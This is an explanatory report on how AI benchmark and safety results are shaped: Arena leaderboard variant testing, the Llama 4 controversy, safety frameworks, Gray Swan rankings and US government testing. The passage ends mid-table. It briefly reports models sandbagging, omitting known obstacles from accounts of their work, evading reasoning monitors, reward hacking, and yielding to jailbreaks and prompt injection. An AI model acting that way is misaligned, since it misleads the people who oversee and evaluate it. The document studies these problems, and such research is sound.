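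The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating, and at 1,000 votes chance alone produces a standard error of about 11 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that a developer breaks this assumption by withdrawing all but its top variant, because this discards the votes for the unlucky variants. The best-of-N formula given earlier implies that the luckiest of 27 identical variants would be rated about 22 points too high.

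Ratings can also go wrong when Arena stops showing a model to visitors. The model's old votes still affect other models' ratings, even though visitors may now be asking different kinds of questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, dropping one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of all retired models.

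### Private variants and a test with identical copies

To find out who was testing in private, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They traced 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. A separate leaderboard for questions about images brought Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small startup, had one variant, and no academic laboratory had any.

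Developers often finish with several candidate models and have to choose one, so testing many variants is not improper in itself. The researchers did not see the private ratings, so they could not check whether Meta published its best one. Their data do not show who at these companies decided to test so many variants, or whether leaders had asked for a high rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how much extra attempts help by submitting its own models to the leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model, Aya Vision 8B, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. A gap that large would arise by chance in about a quarter of such pairs, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. Two variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This gap probably reflects both luck and a real difference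 in how much voters liked the answers. The paper describes these two ratings as the lowest and highest obtained, so 38 points may overstate the usual gain.

Eight of the thirteen researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models. Cohere had an interest in finding fault with the rankings, but only a company that submits models could have run the experiment with identical copies.

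### How much a developer gains

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the gain from larger numbers of variants. In the May 2025 version, a summary puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text puts it at about 50 points from 20. These figures contradict each other, because under the same assumptions more variants cannot produce a smaller gain. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives no figure for the simulated gain.

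Arena replied that the simulation had little to do with its site, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. This objection is strong because the gain depends on that spread. By the best-of-N formula, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between them, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. The formula gives a similar gain of about 14 points for 50 identical variants.

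Arena's estimate leaves out the benefit of finding a variant that voters actually prefer. Arena considers finding such a variant a service, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable for someone who wants a model to chat with. But a reader comparing two companies may draw the wrong conclusion if one tried 27 variants and the other tried one, because the first company's ordinary models may be no better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the gap between the top models was shrinking, which makes small gains matter more.

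Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so statistical noise could explain the difference in their ratings. But noise alone is enough for a developer to benefit from a second attempt, because the developer can report whichever rating is higher.

The two sides also disagreed about favouritism. Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests its earlier policy had not made this clear.

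Private testing also gives a developer access to visitors' questions, which it can use for training. The researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena:

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against a fixed rival on 500 Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
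| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering Arena's questions without gaining general knowledge. Arena objected that an AI model had judged the answers instead of human voters, so the experiment cannot show how many points such training would add on the real leaderboard. It also does not show that any company trained its models this way.

### What Arena changed

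LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 states that all developers may test multiple variants before a release. It also introduced a "preliminary" label for models that had collected votes while still anonymous. The label stays until the model has enough new votes. Before this, Arena could list a newly released model based on 2,000 votes cast before its release. A launch-day rating could therefore come entirely from the votes that had led the developer to pick that variant.

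New votes gradually dilute the effect of luck. If old and new votes count equally, a 22-point gain from luck in 1,000 private votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new ones. Arena could remove the remaining gain by discarding the private votes, which it is already able to do. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

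A later Arena policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers offer a model on Arena shortly before its general release only if they confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has tested the publicly released version. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

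Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena still gives them the model's results without publishing them. Above all, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended ending this practice by making every score permanent and public. Arena has a commercial reason to keep developers happy, because it sells them private evaluations of unreleased models, according to the investment research site Sacra. There is no evidence that these payments affect the public ratings.

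### The case of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025 and took second place on Arena with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version it had tuned for conversation. The Maverick model that people could download was different. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had given the model its correct name. But Meta did not say that the result applied only to the experimental version. When The Verge asked about this, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions.

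Arena's operators partly blamed Meta, writing that it "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and added the downloadable version of the model to the site.

An anonymous post, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* treated as a rumour, made a more serious accusation. The writer claimed to have resigned from Meta and alleged that the company's leaders, facing a deadline at the end of April, had suggested adding benchmark questions to the model's training to make the results look acceptable. If true, this would be direct pressure to game the tests. According to VentureBeat, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, called the claim that Meta had trained on test questions "simply not true" and blamed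 the uneven quality that users had noticed on software that still needed adjusting.

In a Financial Times interview published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Suppose one version of a model scores 80 on conversation and 60 on programming, and another scores 60 on conversation and 80 on programming. A company that reports the higher score on each test can present a single model with 80 on both, although neither version achieved that. Al-Dahle's denial does not contradict LeCun, because it concerned training on test questions, not the choice of version.

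LeCun's account has weaknesses as evidence. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, so he may have heard about the testing from colleagues. He was also starting a rival company based on a different approach to AI. His statement fits what was already public about the Arena entry, but the interview excerpts do not show which other benchmarks were affected.

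LeCun said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had pushed the AI division to work faster, and Windows Central reports that LeCun blamed Llama 4's failure on this. A team that is short of time has a reason to improve its figures by choosing among versions, but LeCun did not say that Zuckerberg asked for better figures. He said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" afterwards, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Zuckerberg might have reacted this way whether his staff had misled him or he had demanded success and been embarrassed by the result. His anger is therefore not evidence that he ordered the selection, nor does it rule out that staff guessed what he wanted. Only the anonymous post alleges an instruction from leaders, and that allegation concerns a different practice, which Meta denies.

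Meta gained little from the selection, since outsiders noticed the mismatch within days. A year later, when Meta presented Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI laboratory, Fortune (2026) described Llama 4 as a widely criticised "dud" and treated the new model's published scores as provisional pending tests by independent experts.

### Which benchmarks companies announce

A company can also influence comparisons through its choice of benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the main announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, for a total of 231 different benchmarks. Of those benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond and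 the programming test LiveCodeBench, were widely used.

These percentages are shares of benchmarks, not of published scores, so they can understate the overlap between companies. If 10 benchmarks each appeared in 50 releases and another 90 appeared in one release each, 90% of the benchmarks would each appear in only one release. But the 10 common ones would account for 500 of the 590 scores, or 85%.

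Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different things. This matters for construct validity, because a company can present a score as evidence of whatever ability it wants to advertise. Companies also increasingly help write the tests. Among the benchmarks published in 2025 that Western developers highlighted, 64.5% of authors had industry affiliations, though not necessarily with the company that used the benchmark.

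Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. Their counts are consistent with this, but there are also innocent explanations. A model that makes images needs different tests from one that writes code, and a developer may try a new benchmark because the old one is saturated. The data cover only one year, so they are limited evidence of whether companies drop tests after disappointing results. Public announcements also do not show the scores a company left out or why it left them out.

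Baack and colleagues deliberately left out system cards, where developers report much of their safety testing. A company might highlight an unusual mix of capability benchmarks in its advertising and still run the same safety tests on every model, or do the reverse.

### What carries over to safety scores

Picking the best result from repeated attempts can inflate safety scores too, and reporting scores from different versions of a model could also mislead readers about safety. A developer could measure resistance to misuse on a cautious version and helpfulness on a more compliant one. Both scores would be accurate, but customers could not get both in the same model.

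Evidence from Arena cannot show how often developers do this with safety scores, because the incentives differ. Every extra point can help on a leaderboard, whereas a model may only have to clear a pass mark on a safety test. In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is the better result, and a developer can get one by trying less hard to draw out what the model can do. That would make no sense on a leaderboard. Selection of safety scores can also be harder to detect. People could download Llama 4 and compare it with the version on Arena, but many leading models are not available to download.

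Arena began ranking models on behavior directly relevant to safety in October 2026, when it launched an Alignment Index. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they carried out tasks for users. It covers failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have made checks. Arena reports improvement from one generation of models to the next.

The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model failed in 1% of sessions, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.17 percentage points. If a developer tested ten equally safe variants this way and published only the best result, it would on average report a failure rate of about 0.73%, more than a quarter below the true rate. There is no evidence that any developer has done this.

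Arena has also shown that changing a measure can alter a ranking of agents. One of its scores used to record how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose one model needs ten corrections and acts on eight of them, while another needs two and acts on one. Under the old method, the first model would score 80% and the second 50%, although the first left more mistakes unfixed. In September 2026 Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so that models also get credit for being right the first time. This helps the newest models, which need fewer corrections. Arena explained the change publicly and promised to release recalculated scores, which would let outsiders separate the effect of the new method from any improvement in the models.

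## Which safety tests AI developers report and which they drop

Baack and colleagues left out system cards. Other researchers have read these cards and developers' release reports, and found that they cover safety patchily. In three disputed cases, a developer's own documents also show how it decided what to test for, or what a test result required it to do.

### Reporting on social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject for no evaluation, 1 for a vague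 mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to put the result in context.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 out of 3 for detail, and outside studies averaged 2.64. Much of this gap probably comes from how the sources were chosen. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was included because it tested for bias, and it apparently lost no points for omitting carbon emissions. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it omitted, so a developer that described two tests in full and skipped the other five subjects would average only 0.86. The gap is therefore better evidence that developers leave subjects out than that they describe their tests badly. Because the scores measure detail, a thorough account of a poor test could still get a 3.

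Some developers also reported less with successive releases. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, but its most recent release in the sample mentioned such tests only vaguely. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. However, the 2022 figure covers only four models, and quarterly averages depend on which developers released models in that quarter. The decline in reporting was also uneven, with the average score for bias rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third.

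Ten interviews with people at companies and nonprofits that build models suggest some reasons. One company interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". These remarks describe staff or companies expecting a bad reception, and neither interviewee mentioned an order. The remarks are few and anonymous, and the second interviewee was generalising about the industry.

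Other interviewees gave more innocent explanations, such as a lack of staff and good methods. But developers used to report environmental impacts, so a lack of methods cannot explain why they stopped. The interviewee who spoke of downplaying bias said that companies often run such tests only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulators. Sensitive content, which can quickly embarrass a company, was the best-covered subject on average.

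The study is a poor guide to tests for more extreme dangers. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because these mostly concern subjects such as biological weapons.

### Grades from an advocacy group

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of those dangers. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the area that covers tests for dangerous abilities, no company scored above a C+.

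The institute also campaigns on AI. It organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until conditions on safety and public support are met. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the grades each gave are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much one harsh reviewer affected the result.

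The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in the index, although Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also gives the reviewers more to credit, so the index partly measures openness.

The Future of Life Institute's tables of evidence are more useful than its grades for finding out what a company tested. According to its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risks for Claude Opus 4, with human and AI scores for comparison, while DeepSeek reported none for R1. In the November edition, the institute noted that Meta had mentioned expert tests of whether Llama 4 could help attackers with biological or chemical weapons, but had not disclosed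 their scope or method.

Another assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Its scores are easier to check because it gives quotations and reasoning for each of its 780 ratings. It also finds that the frameworks fall short. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

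### Whether the results support the conclusions

A company can describe a test in detail and still draw a conclusion that the results do not support. Zach Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in mid-2025. The companies reported that their models scored well on tests of biological or hacking skills, then concluded that the models were not dangerous, usually without explaining why.

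Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems and human experts solve 40%. A company could reasonably say that the model would not help a novice make a weapon, perhaps because the hard part is working with the materials. But it would have to give that reason and say what score would have changed its conclusion. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release. Stein-Perlman also argued that companies were not trying hard enough to draw out what their models could do, which makes the models look less capable than they are.

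His criticism applies less well to some of the 2026 system cards, because companies now admit more often that a model is dangerous. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's card for two models released late that year. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rated both models Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical abilities, and rated Astra High for the ability to speed up AI research. For those abilities, the case for release depends on OpenAI's safeguards, so readers need evidence that the safeguards work.

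The criticism still applies where a company says that a model has not reached a level, as OpenAI does when it says the models fall short of Critical in biology. Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the tests for High biological ability and slightly higher on those for Critical. Mowshowitz worried that the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. He doubted that it belonged at the Critical level but was not confident. The staff survey that Anthropic used to judge Claude Opus 4.6 raises a similar problem, since a survey has no natural pass mark. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's efforts to draw out its models' abilities but asked it to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Of Stein-Perlman's two complaints, the one about missing pass marks has held up better, at least for Anthropic.

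The GPT-6.2 card also includes results that a company keen to look good might have left out. OpenAI reported that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. It had also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so it changed what they refuse. Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

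OpenAI wrote that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. But OpenAI's study of models that often reason about what a tester wants, described earlier, suggests the opposite, so it is unclear whether recognising tests raises or lowers the scores.

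### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. The second version, published on 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion. It tracked only abilities that could plausibly cause severe harm, and the harm had to be new, measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

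The effect is visible in two successive system cards, for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and for o3 and o4-mini the day after the new framework appeared:

| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
| Kept | Refusing harmful requests; resisting jailbreaks; false statements about people; social bias; questions on biological threats; hacking puzzles |
| Changed | Tests of "model autonomy" became tests of "AI self-improvement", with several of the same programming tasks |
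| Added | Attacks on a simulated computer network; reproducing AI research papers |
| Dropped | Persuasion, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay |

The framework explains the last change and the new name, while the additions extend testing in areas OpenAI still tracks. In MakeMePay, the model tries to persuade another AI model to give it money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other model to say a secret word. GPT-4.5 succeeded more often than OpenAI's earlier models on both tests, and OpenAI rated its persuasion risk as medium. OpenAI stopped reporting the two tests just after these results, which were its worst.

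There are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI dropped the persuasion tests to hide those results. It had already published the results, and a medium rating did not block a release. In February it had also said that it was rethinking how to assess persuasion, and had held one model back from outside software developers in the meantime. The tests had poor construct validity, because fooling another AI model is weak evidence that a model can fool people. The o3 card also kept a test on which o3 did badly, reporting false statements in 33% of its answers to questions about people, twice the rate of its predecessor o1.

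Critics objected more to the decision than to the loss of these two tests. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Usage rules and misuse investigations mostly work after release, whereas the old framework could have stopped the release of a highly persuasive model. A model that slowly changed millions of people's opinions might also never meet the new criteria, which favour harms that are sudden and easy to count. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general. The published documents do not show what part he played in removing the category.

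OpenAI has since added tests of other effects on users. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists mental health benchmarks that use simulated users and tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a limit for the risk of losing control of a model, based on the honesty benchmark MASK. Its framework allowed release if the model lied in fewer than half of the test cases. MASK first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, for example by asking it to write publicity for a company with something to hide. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, but an evasive answer does not.

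xAI's reasoning was that a tendency to deceive makes a model harder to control. A public benchmark with a numerical limit also answers Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing pass marks, and lets outsiders repeat the test. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

Stein-Perlman nevertheless criticised this threshold too. Lying when a user's instructions encourage it is very different from secretly working against the people in charge, and a developer could train a model to do well on MASK without making it any easier to control. The 50% limit was also generous. Grok 4 passed despite lying in 43% of cases, and Grok 4.1 passed that November with a rate of 49% in its reasoning mode. If the test had 1,000 questions, the standard error of that second score would be about 1.6 points, so the true rate could have been 50% or higher.

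xAI published the framework and Grok 4's score on the same day, but nobody has shown that it set the limit so that Grok 4 would pass. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, also leads the Center for AI Safety, which created MASK with Scale AI. His two roles may explain why xAI knew the benchmark well, but not why it chose a limit of 50%. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a release decision.

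### Which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed

A developer can also publish a result and then dispute which safeguards it requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as its first model with High hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages work. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and so breaking a new California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

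OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

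OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card at the time of release, which suggests it was not trying to hide it. But it also acknowledged in the card that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Under its interpretation, whether the safeguards were needed therefore depended on one of the abilities it was least able to measure. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by clarifying the framework before it tested the model. The public record does not show whether anyone proposed that, or whether the planned release date affected the interpretation.

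### Gray Swan's two rankings

Even when outsiders choose the tests, their choice affects which developer ranks highest. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives results for two of them. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The other measures prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

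Google also had one of the worst published scores for reward hacking, 62.8%, but that was for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a different product line. These figures therefore don't show that Gemini 4 resists attackers well but cheats on its tasks.

With 17 benchmarks, most developers can probably find one that makes them look good. If six developers had equally safe models and the test results were statistically independent, each would have about a 95% chance of coming first on at least one. Any developer that came first could truthfully announce that it led an independent safety ranking.

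The scores also depend on the design of each test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a reward-hacking rate of 4.1%, which was 3.3 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so the order at the top could change if Gray Swan replaced a single scenario. That could not close the gap to xAI's Grok 4.7, which had a rate of 50.9%. The prompt-injection scores depend on the limit of 15 attacks. If every attack had the same small chance of success, a model that was breached 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks would be breached about 14% of the time within 100.

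Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also does business with many of the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced a $40 million investment in the company and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used its platform. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance as customers.

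Some of what Gray Swan sells is closely related to what it measures. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and private comparisons of successive versions of a model. A developer could use those comparisons to find its safest version or, as on Arena, just the one that scores best. Developers that help sponsor a contest run by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute also receive all the attacks that contestants tried, and can use them to test their next models. Those models may then resist Gray Swan's style of attack better than other attacks.

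These ties have not produced an obvious pattern of favouritism. Gray Swan developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst prompt-injection score, at 94.3%. xAI and Google are Gray Swan customers, but they did badly on reward hacking. OpenAI's first place is more awkward because Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, is on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. He also chaired OpenAI's safety and security committee, according to Datadog's 2025 biography *Zico Kolter*. There is no evidence that he influenced the ranking.

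### Who can overrule the testers

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises on whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The company's leaders make the decision and can reject the group's advice, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. The institute also found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. None of this shows that leaders at either company have overruled a safety finding.

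OpenAI's board committee is a further check. In 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board and have "full observation rights" on the for-profit company's board. His committee could in principle find out whether a commercial deadline had affected a test, but outsiders would learn this only if the committee or the company told them.

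Leaders can also limit testing by setting a tight schedule, without saying anything about results. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. These testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage limits. Some tests then never appear in a system card because nobody had time to run them, and no document records a decision to leave them out.

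## Political pressure on government testing of AI models

A government testing body has no model to sell, so it should feel less commercial pressure than a developer or a contractor paid by developers. But it answers to politicians, who also prefer some results to others. In the United States, critics have claimed that government testers choose tests that favour American models, that officials withhold results, and that the White House has weakened the testers' independence. There is little evidence that anyone chose tests for their results. It is well established that officials have withheld some results, but not why they did so. The claim about independence has the most support.

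### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Under voluntary agreements with developers, CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, sometimes before release. It also compares American models with foreign ones. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

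CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* describes a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and other groups that the institute set up in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, secured agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*.

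Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI that June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI continued to test for hacking and weapons risks, but it also became industry's main contact in government and was tasked with opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That task gives it a reason to want American models to look good. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, criticised the move away from academia and civil society. She wrote that the narrowing began under Biden, when a planned working group on "Society and Technology" became one on "Safety & Security".

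In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI, and the White House forced him out after four days. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. It would be reasonable to object to a recent Anthropic employee overseeing tests of the company's models, but it is not known whether that was why he was removed. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

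By then CAISI had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump started calling AI "super intelligence" in September. The change probably happened around the end of that month, since NIST last edited *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI, on 30 September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

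### A red-teaming report that NIST never published

The earliest allegation of withheld results concerns work by NIST rather than CAISI. In October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, about 40 researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems, which means trying to make them misbehave. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a generator of video avatars and a security product.

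The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups if the request was in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The exercise also tested NIST's own guide to AI risks, and some of the guide's categories were reportedly too vague to use.

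One participant confirmed that the report never came out, in a post on a Williams College website called *unofficial publication* (2025). The participant noted that it was January 2025 and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". Several people told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

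If WIRED's sources are right, the new leaders did not need to give an order because officials had guessed what they would dislike. The officials may have been only partly right. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for this kind of red-teaming, but it also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework, and the exercise had tested whether systems would spread disinformation. The change of president may not be the whole explanation, because a former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release such studies under Biden.

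The number 139 leaves out the attempts that failed, so it is not a failure rate and could not have shown which system was safest. Company representatives attended the exercise, so developers could learn about the flaws directly. Outside researchers lost more, because they could have used the report to check whether later versions had the same weaknesses.

### DeepSeek and the Commerce Secretary

CAISI's best-known publications are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

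| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
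| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading ones |

Above these findings in the same announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", which is a partisan but recognisable summary of the ability scores. He also said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That goes well beyond the evidence, because the only foreign models CAISI had tested were DeepSeek's.

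In its AI Action Plan, the administration had openly directed CAISI to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish how closely they followed the Communist Party's line. This limited what the tests could find, because a test for Chinese government narratives cannot show whether American models repeat their own government's claims. The order does not make the results wrong, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as noise.

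### The eight-month lag

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The scores below show how both could be true:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
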